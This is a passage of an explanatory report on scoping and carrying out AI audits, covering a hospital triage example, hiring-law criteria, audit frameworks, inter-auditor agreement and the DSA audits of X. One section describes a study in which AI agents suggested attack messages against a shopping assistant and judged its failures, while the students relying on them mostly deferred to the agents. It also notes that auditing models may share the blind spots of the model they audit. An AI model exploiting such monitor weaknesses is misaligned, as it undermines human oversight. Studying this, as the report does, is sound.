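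The testing method also affects what the auditor can include. The UK's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes testing medical AI in a hospital alongside doctors, without using its output to make decisions about patients. This is safer for a new product. But if nurses never act on the suggestions, the auditor can't see how they would respond to them, and would have to narrow the claim to the assistant's output. In this example the hospital already uses the assistant, so the auditor can test the wider claim.

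The auditor gives a reason for each exclusion:

- Children and patients who arrive by ambulance, because nurses triage them without the assistant.
- The model's training and its behaviour in other products, because neither the hospital nor the vendor has the evidence.
- Whether patients fare better than they would without the assistant, because the trial has no comparison group.
- Data protection, because the hospital has commissioned a separate assessment, which the report will name.

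The reasons for an exclusion help readers judge whether it is harmless. Patients may care a great deal about privacy, so the auditor has to tell them where to look.

The auditor then states what would make the conclusion lapse. Staufer and colleagues call these obsolescence criteria and give substantial further training, changes to components and a new setting as examples. For the triage assistant, the conclusion might lapse after a year, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or its instructions, or if the hospital changes the screen settings or the group of patients. If the vendor updates the assistant every month, a full audit would be out of date almost immediately. The parties could agree in advance that the auditor will instead run the saved notes of the 4,000 patients through each new version and count how many suggestions change. This smaller check would show whether the assistant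 had become worse, but not whether nurses had come to rely on it more.

### What published reports leave out

Few published evaluations give this much context. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The scores measure how thoroughly each report described the work, not the quality of the work. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest for describing their limitations (1.30) and what was evaluated (1.25), and much lower for describing access and resources (0.35) and the selection, payment and conflicts of interest of the assessors (0.15). None described what would make its results obsolete.

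Thirteen of the 20 reports came from developers writing about their own models, and a low score for auditor access means less for those reports. The other seven came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. Three of those seven gave minimal information about access, and none explained how the assessors were chosen or paid. Five of the 20 reports received full marks for describing what was evaluated, though none of them included an expiry condition, so a report can score highly on this scale with an incomplete scope.

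Staufer and colleagues checked 21 governance frameworks, including the policies of six AI companies, and found that only two called for reports to disclose the auditor's access and resources.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found similar gaps in about 102,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. It reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For a typical benchmark, documents filled in only 10.7% of the fields in the study's reporting scheme. Some of the missing details may exist in papers that the study's database doesn't capture, but a reader who relies on a published score would still have to find them. Brundage and colleagues report that, by some analyses, reporting on frontier AI has become worse over time.

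### Two scope statements

The hospital's first draft for the triage assistant reads:

> The auditor will assess whether the triage assistant, including its underlying AI model, is safe, accurate and fair for emergency patients and meets recognised standards for trustworthy AI.

No auditor could support a conclusion this broad. It gives no measure or limit for "safe" and "fair", and it doesn't name the standards. "Emergency patients" includes children, for whom the hospital doesn't use the assistant. The model falls inside the boundary, although nobody involved can supply evidence about its training. Because the conclusion has no version or date, the vendor could keep quoting it after replacing the model.

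The auditor and the hospital sign this version instead:

> The auditor will assess the hospital's claim that nurses using the triage assistant give too low a category to fewer than 5% of adults who need one of the two most urgent categories. The regional health authority will use the conclusion to decide whether to continue the trial. The assessment covers every adult who walks into the main emergency department in March 2027 and is triaged by a nurse using version 4.2 of the assistant. The assistant will run on the model version of 12 January 2027 and show its suggestion before the nurse chooses a category. Two senior doctors will judge each patient's urgency from the triage notes without seeing the assistant's suggestion or the nurse's category, and a third will settle disagreements. The auditor will support the claim only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is below 5%. The report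 will give separate figures for patients who needed an interpreter, but no conclusion about them. The assessment excludes children, ambulance arrivals, the model's training, its use in other products, patients' later health and data protection. The annex gives the reasons for these exclusions and lists the access that the hospital and the vendor have agreed to give. The conclusion lapses on 31 March 2028, or earlier if the model, the instructions, the screen settings or the group of patients changes.

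Another auditor could repeat this test, and the hospital could fail it, possibly through bad luck. If nurses' true error rate were 3%, the hospital would still miss the target in about four of every ten tests with 400 urgent patients. The health authority should therefore know before it signs that a failure wouldn't prove the assistant dangerous.

The design also has a weakness that the auditor should disclose. The doctors judge urgency from the nurse's notes, so if the nurse didn't ask about chest pain, the doctors may miss it too. The auditor could show them each patient's eventual diagnosis, but hindsight would then make some reasonable decisions look like mistakes.

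## What do standardised tools settle, and what is left to professional judgement?

The hospital's auditor designed a test for one product in one emergency department, and two senior doctors had to read the notes of 4,000 patients. A health authority that buys fifty AI products can't pay for fifty tests like that. It would probably want a quicker tool that auditors apply in the same way to every system, such as a checklist, questionnaire, benchmark, metric or scoring grid. These standardised tools take some decisions away from both the auditor and the client, but even the most detailed leave the auditor with decisions that can change the result.

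### The case for a fixed method

A fixed method lets buyers compare products. If one supplier of hiring software reports the gap in average scores between men and women, and another reports the gap in interview rates, an employer can't tell which product treats women better. New York City avoids this by requiring every hiring audit to report impact ratios. Brundage and colleagues point out that consistent methods also make auditors easier to supervise.

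Fixed methods are also cheaper, because auditors don't have to design each test from scratch. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, many organisations rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms. Few could afford a custom audit of each one.

The client also has less room to shape the result when a law or standard sets the measure in advance. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to measure whether a tool treats women fairly, and the tool does badly on two of them. A client that can choose will probably publish one of the other three, and every figure in its report will be true.

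However, the client then knows what to optimise. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a metric becomes a target, people work on the metric and neglect what it was supposed to measure. A vendor could adjust its hiring tool until the impact ratio rises above 0.8 and change nothing else. BABL AI, the auditing firm behind the *Framework*, accepts that companies could work backwards from its published criteria to game its audits, though it doesn't think the danger is immediate.

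### How auditors worked without agreed methods

In 2022 most AI auditors were improvising their methods. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries that year for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. The audits followed the same broad stages as a financial audit (planning, performing and reporting), but the work in each stage varied widely. Auditors and clients often renegotiated the scope, length and output during the audit. Even auditors who began with a standard framework adapted it to each client. Many had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded. One said that when her team went back to a system a year later, the metrics it had developed for the first audit no longer fitted.

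*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 AI audit tools up to September 2023 and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners. More than 180 of the tools helped auditors set or manage standards, more than 110 measured performance, and only two helped auditors communicate their results. Only 8% of the standards tools came with code or data, and 75 were statements of principle. An auditor who adopted a principle such as "AI should be fair" still had to work out how to test for it.

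The practitioners wanted frameworks that were both more standardised and more specific to each context. These aims are hard to combine, because a checklist that suits a hospital will have the wrong questions for a bank. One interviewee asked of the laws that were starting to require audits, "What are we auditing for?" Many built their own tools, and one described the field's approaches as "quite ad hoc". A lack of alternatives wasn't the only reason for building tools. One in-house auditor said that controlling the testing infrastructure gave the team's verdicts more weight with colleagues.

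Some interviewees also doubted whether popular tools worked. SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, had the most users of any performance tool on the software-sharing site GitHub. Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that SHAP's values may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was fair, although official guidance often recommends the tool. They also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

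Both studies recruited some of their interviewees through personal contacts, and both predate today's certification schemes for AI agents. They are better evidence of why auditors wanted common methods than of how auditors work now.

### Inside a criterion audit

BABL AI's "criterion audit" is an attempt at a common method. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, which BABL AI first breaks down into criteria. Each criterion should be specific enough for an auditor to say clearly, from the available evidence, whether the system meets it. The audit has five stages:

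1. The auditor learns about the system and the company's processes through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents, and the auditor forms an initial opinion on each criterion. The auditor can ask for more documents or interview staff.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that shows whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors first.
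5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

In this version the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the work, which the IAASB would call an attestation. BABL AI argues that auditors who ran the tests might be too close to them to judge them critically, but accepts that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. The choice between the two approaches is a matter of judgement.

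BABL AI wrote 14 criteria with 38 sub-criteria for audits under New York's hiring law. The city requires only an analysis of disparate impact, meaning differences in how often the tool selects people from different groups. BABL AI added governance and risk assessment because it thinks an auditor can't tell whether the analysis is reliable without knowing who was responsible for it and what risks they had considered.

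| Part of the audit | What the criteria settle | What the auditor must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Age of the data; which statistical test to use for large and small samples; how to calculate each group's rate | Whether the data suit the purpose; whether the company chose the right outcome to count; whether its pass mark is reasonable |
| Governance | Someone must be accountable for disparate impact, with defined duties carried out before the audit began | Whether that person or committee has real influence over changes to the product |
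| Risk assessment | The company must have completed one in the past year | Whether it found the relevant risks and assessed them rigorously |

Twelve of the 38 sub-criteria require the company to justify a choice, and the auditor has to decide whether the justification is good enough. Even the familiar 0.8 threshold for a group's impact ratio works this way. If the ratio is lower, the company must justify the group's disadvantage, so a ratio of 0.65 with a persuasive explanation could meet the criterion.

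The criteria also depend on how BABL AI reads the law. The city's written guidance forbids auditors to infer applicants' sex or race. But after a public question-and-answer session and follow-up exchanges with officials, BABL AI concluded that inference might be acceptable for test data, and it wrote criteria to allow it. A firm that relied only on the written guidance could reject an analysis that BABL AI would accept.

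### Which rate, and which page?

The choice of outcome can reverse the result. One of BABL AI's sub-criteria requires the company to justify what it counts as a positive outcome for an applicant, and the auditor then judges whether interview rates or hiring rates are more appropriate. In this invented example, 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply to an employer that uses a screening tool.

| Outcome | Men | Women | Impact ratio | z-score |
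|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 400 (20%) | 360 (18%) | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Hired | 80 (4%) | 56 (2.8%) | 0.70 | 2.1 |

The criteria allow the auditor either to accept interview rates or to insist on hiring rates. Interview rates give a ratio above 0.8 and a gap that isn't statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 1.96, while hiring rates give a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

The right choice depends on how the employer uses the tool. If the tool only decides who gets an interview, and interviewers never see its score, the interview rate isolates the tool's effect and the rest of the gap comes from the interviewers. If interviewers see the score, it may influence them too, and the interview rate would not include that effect. No formula can determine which situation applies, but the auditor might find out by talking to the recruiters.

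BABL AI gives another hypothetical case, in which the software's layout matters. A tool marks 50 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women as suitable, an impact ratio of 1. It lists candidates in order of score, 20 to a page, and the first page has 15 men and 5 women. If recruiters contact only the people on the first page, 7.5% of the men and 2.5% of the women hear from the employer, a ratio of 0.33.

An auditor who looked only at the statistics would have no reason to ask about pages. In BABL AI's example, the company has identified this risk in its risk assessment. The auditor reviewing that document should tell the colleague reviewing the statistics, who must then decide whether the company's chosen outcome still makes sense. The fixed criteria help by requiring an auditor to read the risk assessment, but they can't ensure that the company has noticed the problem or that the two auditors talk to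 each other.

BABL AI says auditors get little training for grey areas like these, so most learn on the job. It also says that little stops audit firms from making their audits easy to pass, and that a firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires puts its own business at risk. All of the *Framework*'s authors work for BABL AI, which sells these audits, so the company has an interest in showing that the method works. The *Framework* doesn't compare the verdicts of different auditors.

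### Grading a system from idea to monitoring

A team at Carnegie Mellon University has built a broader tool, which isn't tied to any one law. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "assurance" to mean a more constructive exercise than an audit, one that assessors repeat throughout a system's life. The framework has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix shows how far each of six groups is involved at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities.
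- An interview protocol lists questions for each group.
- A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice (lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading) for each topic within a stage. The assessor rates the process and the outcome separately.
- A report template sets out the results and recommendations.

The assessor finishes by giving the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means the assessor didn't have enough access to carry out the evaluation. The other three all require adequate access and are, in ascending order, failing to meet baseline expectations, meeting them without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice. Giving inadequate access its own grade is a good idea, because a company that withholds its records can't present the result as a pass with a few gaps.

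The descriptions in the maturity matrix are much more specific than "AI should be fair", but assessors still have to interpret them. One row covers how well a system suits the organisation that will use it. The outcome is basic if the system "somewhat fits into the business model" and intermediate if it "mostly fits". If the triage assistant adds a minute to each assessment but saves doctors time later, one assessor might decide that it somewhat fits and another that it mostly fits. The difference matters because the intermediate level counts as best practice in the final grading and the basic level doesn't.

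Kim and colleagues piloted the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The team interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool.

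The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would probably have missed. At the private firm, leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. At the public agency, an end-user wanted concrete information on what the housing tool did for people further down the line, but had no way to get it. In one of the pilots, the intended users had so little say at the start that a designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the organisation never deployed the system.

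The pilots are weaker evidence for the framework's ratings than for its interviews. The team didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so it couldn't properly test the half of the maturity matrix that deals with outcomes. It interviewed nobody from the affected communities. It also revised the interview questions between the two pilots, which is sensible when developing a tool but makes the assessments harder to compare.

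The team then interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who worked mainly in finance and the car industry. The experts saw a ten-minute presentation but didn't use the framework. Most thought it was sound and expected experienced professionals to learn it easily. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes. Two thought the process wasn't prone to error and that professionals could recover from any errors. Three thought errors could come from differences in assessors' skills and judgement, and one of them warned that the consequences could be "quite severe" if the system was risky.

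Their other comments suggest why the wording can't be fully standardised. One called the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Terms such as "harm" mean different things in finance and in healthcare. An end-user in the housing pilot struggled with some of the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors must be able to rephrase questions, tighten definitions and decide whom to question most closely at each stage, and that training should teach them how.

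Rephrasing a question can help a tenant understand it and give a better answer, but two assessors who rephrase it differently may get different answers. An assessor could reduce this problem by recording the changes, so that a reviewer can check whether each rephrased question still covers the same thing. The funders of the research include the accounting firm PwC, which may have a commercial interest in a market for this kind of assurance.

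### When software helps the auditor judge

Developers of auditing software hope to reduce the need for human judgement, or at least the time it takes. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that judgement when AI agents help at several stages of an audit. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never tried to break an AI system, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first.

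Three agents helped the students. One suggested messages that might make the assistant misbehave, another read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. Students could accept, change or ignore anything the agents produced.

With help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, and the average number of different strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. This is an advantage for an auditor with a short deadline. But the students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, with no check by an independent expert, and with help they did so after reading the second agent's opinion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater readiness to call an attack successful.

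How much judgement the students kept depended on the task:

- When choosing what to try, they kept a good deal. Of the 71 students, 21 ignored the suggestions entirely and 17 mixed them with their own. Others found that the suggestions shaped their thinking, and one began to write messages in the same style.
- When classifying failures, they mostly followed the software. It flagged 275 of 310 exchanges. On those, students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time.
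- When writing reports, they contributed very little. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafts without changing a word.

The students counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the exchanges the software flagged didn't count as successes. They seem to have been much more willing to disagree with the software about whether an attack had worked than to change the label or the severity. A manager reading the audit would see all three judgements in the record and might reasonably assume that a person had thought about each one.

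Students also rated more exchanges as high or critical in severity when they had AI help (43%, compared with 14% without it). The agents may have led them to more serious failures, or the second agent may have made minor ones seem worse. Because all three agents were present at once, the study can't separate these explanations.

Professionals who sign their reports might edit more than students in a classroom exercise, but they also work under time pressure. SecureBio, for example, had four days to test OpenAI's Astra. In the hospital's test, doctors judge each patient before seeing the assistant's suggestion. As a simple precaution, an auditor could likewise record a verdict before opening the software's. This would take longer but give the auditor two opinions to compare.

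Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems in online retail. One said their job was no longer necessarily to attack systems but "to manage the red teaming agents", the AI agents that do the attacking. They wanted to know how recent the agents' techniques were, why the agents had suggested a particular message and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. Some of the judgement had therefore moved from individual exchanges to choosing and maintaining the auditing software.

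A mistake at that level can affect every audit that uses the software. The shopping assistant and the agents that audited it all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and some of the professionals worried that a model may share the blind spots of the model it audits. Changes to the software can also look like changes in the product. If an agent flags 40 failures in March and 20 in June, the product may have improved, or the agent may have become more lenient. The auditor could check by running the March version of the agent on the June conversations.

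### A standard process with a free choice of methods

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which every audit of a frontier AI company would follow the same steps for scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, monitoring and reporting. Within those steps, auditors would choose their own metrics, decide how to draw out a model's abilities and define what counts as success or failure. The company could not limit them to validating methods it had chosen in advance.

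The argument for leaving room for professional judgement is that standards often take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. A rigid standard could leave auditors following a checklist while they miss the actual risks. But if auditors have too much freedom, companies can look for a lenient one, and auditors can cut corners. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals, let the practices change, and have an independent body oversee the auditors. They would also keep loosely structured attempts to break a system, because these can reveal problems nobody has thought to put on a checklist.

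If one auditor gives a model 50 attempts at each hacking task and another gives a rival model five, the second model may look safer only because it had fewer attempts. The two reports might have identical headings and still not be comparable. A structured record such as an Audit Card could show the difference in attempts, but readers would have to work out how it affected the results.

Brundage and colleagues suggest pre-registration, a safeguard used in science. Auditors would write down their questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing any results, so that neither they nor the company could later choose the measure that gives the answer they prefer. In the hiring example, the auditor would have to choose between interview rates and hiring rates before calculating either. The auditor could still choose badly, but a critic could examine the choice separately from the result.

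Pre-registration works less well when an auditor discovers something unexpected, such as the effect of the first page of candidates. The auditor should be free to investigate and to report the new finding as exploratory, alongside the planned result. Brundage and colleagues propose this mixture of fixed steps and free methods but haven't tested whether it produces better audits than a detailed standard. It seems best suited to frontier models, for which a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. There is more reason to fix the calculation as well in a law intended to make hundreds of employers publish comparable hiring figures.

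### Would two auditors agree?

If standard tools work as intended, two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. The IAASB requires criteria to be reliable, meaning that different practitioners can apply them with reasonably consistent results. None of the studies above gave two independent auditors the same system and compared their verdicts. Kim and colleagues checked that two researchers found similar themes in three interview transcripts, but this tested their own analysis, not the maturity ratings.

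In New York, the city department and the State Comptroller's staff checked the same companies' published audits, and the Comptroller's staff found many more potential problems. The two groups may have been looking for different things, and they were reviewing audits, not carrying them out. Still, they reached different findings despite having a detailed law and the same documents.

The 96% match between people and software in the student study is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people had seen the software's answer first. Similarly, agreement between two auditors wouldn't mean much unless they worked separately.

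Even then, a high percentage can mislead. Suppose two auditors each assess 100 criteria and each decides that the company has failed 10. They agree on 86 of the 100, which looks respectable. But if they had handed out their 10 failures at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both pass almost everything. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

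(0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. These two auditors identified only three failures in common. A company could receive a very different list of things to fix depending on which one it hired.

Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for regular analysis of audit quality, including whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also suggest that a future oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Repeating the audit of a whole frontier company would be expensive. Giving two auditors the same documents would be much cheaper if their verdicts were compared only on the points that call for judgement, such as the 12 sub-criteria in BABL AI's scheme that require a justification. If the auditors often disagreed about one of these sub-criteria, BABL AI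 could rewrite it or add examples of good and bad justifications.

Agreement wouldn't prove that the auditors were right. In the earlier example of an employer with a pass mark of 85, two auditors who used New York's median-based calculation would agree on a ratio that hid how much worse women were doing. A third auditor who asked how the employer used the scores might disagree with both and be the only one to notice the disparity.

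## What happens when auditor and auditee disagree about scope?

Two auditors who disagree about a hiring tool can each publish a verdict and let readers compare them. An auditor who disagrees with the auditee is in a weaker position, because the auditee holds the evidence and often has a say in what the auditor publishes. They may disagree about:

- What counts as the system. In its 2026 risk report, the social network X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that X mostly meant images made elsewhere, although it is under investigation over images from its own chatbot, Grok.
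- Which versions and uses the audit covers. A vendor may call a change to its product's instructions a wording fix, while the auditor regards the result as a new version.
- What the auditor may see. METR's access at OpenAI was in dispute before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.
- What the auditor may publish. METR could report that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, but not what the evidence was.
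- How the auditee describes the result. A company with one certified agent may advertise itself as certified.

### From the contract to the regulator

In the hospital example, suppose the vendor rewrites the triage assistant's instructions without warning on 14 March, during the test month. The vendor calls this a wording fix and refuses to hand over the change log.

The auditor starts with the engagement terms. Under the signed scope, the conclusion lapses if the instructions change, so nobody needs to argue about what counts as an update. But the vendor didn't sign the scope, so the hospital has to demand the log under its own contract with the vendor.

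Next, the auditor lets the hospital and the vendor correct factual errors. If the vendor can prove that the new instructions never reached the emergency department, the auditor should drop the point. If the vendor argues that the change was too small to affect nurses, the auditor can reject that as an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct facts without influencing the conclusions.

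If the vendor still refuses, the auditor can take the dispute to senior managers and then to a mediator. Brundage and colleagues propose clear escalation routes and independent mediation for disputes about the scope or burden of access requests. They want quick decisions, because delay can obstruct an audit. A two-day dispute would have taken up half of the four days SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra.

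Meanwhile, the auditor can look for the same information elsewhere, for example by testing the old and new instructions on the same patient notes, if the hospital still has both versions. If no substitute is adequate, the report should state a scope limitation and explain what evidence was missing, who withheld it and which part of the conclusion its absence affects.

The limitation may force the auditor to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. Here the vendor's refusal would leave the auditor with only the first 13 days of March, and about 170 urgent patients instead of 400. To support the hospital's claim with 95% confidence, the auditor could then accept at most 3 errors by nurses instead of 12. If the nurses' true error rate were 3%, the hospital would pass only about one time in four, compared with six times in ten for the full month.

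The auditor could also withdraw, which keeps its name off a misleading report. But the health authority then gets no assessment and may never learn why, unless the engagement terms let the auditor explain. Finally, a regulator with the necessary power could demand the log or rule on the claim itself, though by then the hospital may be using a different version.

### ISA 705 and withheld evidence

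Financial auditors have detailed rules for disagreements about scope in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, usually cited as ISA 705. This is an IAASB standard, and the copy cited here is from IRBA, the South African audit regulator. It covers audits of financial statements, so AI auditors can borrow from it but don't have to follow it.

Sometimes a company's management limits the scope after the auditor has accepted the work. If the limit is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must take these steps:

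1. Ask management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, tell the people who oversee it, such as the board, and work out whether other procedures could supply the evidence.
3. If they can't, qualify the opinion where undetected errors could be material but not pervasive.
4. Where undetected errors could be both material and pervasive, withdraw if that is practicable and legal. Otherwise, disclaim an opinion.

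In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of whatever they couldn't check, while in a disclaimer they give no opinion. Errors are pervasive if they aren't confined to particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps the same definition.

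| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer, or withdrawal if management imposed the limit |

An auditor can give an adverse opinion only with sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. If a company stops the auditor from watching the stocktake, the auditor may give a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, but can't give an adverse opinion because of the refusal alone. The auditor may also reassess the risk of fraud or drop the client. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole must explain why, and can't approve individual parts of the accounts in the same report.

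An AI auditor could use the same distinction. If a developer withholds records for one minor internal tool, the auditor can exclude that tool and still reach a conclusion about the rest. If the developer won't show that the model under test is the one it released, every test result is in doubt, and the auditor should decline to give an opinion.

### Adverse inference

Brundage and colleagues propose a tougher response. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw "adverse inferences", counting the refusal as evidence against the company. They describe this as consistent with established practice and cite ISA 705, but ISA 705 doesn't go that far. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests but refuses to show the test logs. An auditor following ISA 705's approach would report being unable to check the claim, while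 one drawing an adverse inference would presume that the logs show a worse figure.

The argument for the tougher rule is that a disclaimer does little harm to an AI developer. A listed company can't easily accept one, because investors and lenders expect audited accounts, but few of a developer's customers would notice if an assessor reported that it couldn't check something. If refusing access never led to anything worse than a disclaimer, a company whose logs showed problems would have a strong reason to refuse.

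However, a refusal is much weaker evidence of bad logs if developers with good logs often refuse too. Suppose 30% of developers have bad logs, and 80% of those refuse to show them. If only 20% of the other developers refuse, a refusal raises the probability of bad logs from 30% to 63%. If 60% of the others refuse, perhaps because the logs contain customers' data or trade secrets, the probability rises only to 36%. Frontier developers are secretive about much of their work, so the second case may be more realistic.

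Brundage and colleagues partly address this problem by limiting the rule to unjustified refusals and calling for fair arbitration of disagreements. The arbitrator could be an "auditor of auditors", which they hope governments will create on the model of the body that oversees American financial auditors. Until it exists, an auditor can report that the company hasn't supported its claim, which is accurate whatever the logs contain and leaves the company responsible for proving it.

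### The EU's audits of large platforms

The best public record of these disputes comes from audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. These audits cover some uses of AI, such as the systems that recommend posts and videos. Platforms must publish both the auditor's report and their own reply.

The European Commission can designate a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The service must then pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Nineteen services published audits in the first round in 2024, and the second round expanded to 23, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

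Companies have disputed whether they belong on the list, and the EU has no official method for counting users. The provider of Stripchat, a live video platform, reported about 31 million users after excluding the 49% of visitors who had looked at only one page. The Commission rejected that deduction, used a figure of about 62 million and designated the service in December 2023. The provider later changed its method and arrived at about 37 million. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026, almost three years after the designation, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's power to reject the deduction if it gave sufficient reasons.

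The Commission's delegated regulation, which sets detailed rules for these audits, requires auditors to analyse the risk of non-compliance and choose their tests accordingly. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, it also sets out how platforms should check an auditor's skills and independence. The auditor gives one of three conclusions for each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

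Platforms still settle part of the scope before the auditor starts. Apple (2025) says it is responsible for interpreting the requirements, defining ambiguous terms and developing benchmarks for the audit of its App Store. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes the publication of platforms' benchmarks in the first round of audits as useful, since readers can at least see what standard each platform chose.

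The vaguest obligations concern "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that most auditors checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing these risks and avoided judging the risks themselves. Platforms must carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, without saying that any particular launch should have been assessed this way. This avoids a dispute about which features the duty covers, but leaves that decision to the platform.

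### X and its two auditors

The European Contact Group, whose members include the audit firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission is already investigating. It argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the online marketplace AliExpress all issued disclaimers on systemic risk. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was less cautious, although the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023.

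FTI still reached conclusions, and two of those on systemic risk were negative. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had assessed data risks separately but failed to produce that assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while limiting how many people see them. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to consider whether it also created risks.

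FTI didn't always draw an adverse inference when evidence was missing. It gave "no conclusion" on X's duty under the DSA to keep the documents supporting its risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that X had kept them.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO.

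BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on 10 sub-articles of the Act because the Commission was investigating them. They include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which FTI had judged. BDO said it hadn't obtained enough documentation of the reasons and benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings, and called this a circumstance beyond X's control.

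The report is confusing. BDO says it expressed conclusions on 75 requirements, but that total seems to include the 10 on which it reached no conclusion. Another 14 were not triggered during the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes for them. The remaining 51 received a "positive" or "positive with comments" conclusion. The report's summary puts the 10 under the heading "Not Applicable Sub Articles", and only a colour code shows that they do apply but are under investigation.

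BDO called its overall opinion "Negative" (Qualified), although it hadn't reached a negative conclusion on any obligation. Under the delegated regulation, an overall negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. Under ISA 705, an adverse opinion requires evidence of a problem, and BDO wrote that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion. In effect, it declined to conclude on 10 obligations and approved the rest, which the word "negative" doesn't convey. In its published reply, X (2025) emphasised BDO's statement that the overall result would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

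ISA 705 allows for gaps in evidence that are beyond a company's control, such as when the authorities have seized its accounting records. But X still had its own records. BDO was missing the Commission's reasoning, and under the DSA, auditors assess whether a platform complies with the law, not whether the Commission will agree. BDO has a better case on systemic risk, where there are no settled benchmarks, than on more concrete duties. For example, an auditor doesn't need to know the Commission's planned arguments to test whether outsiders can use X's archive of advertisements.

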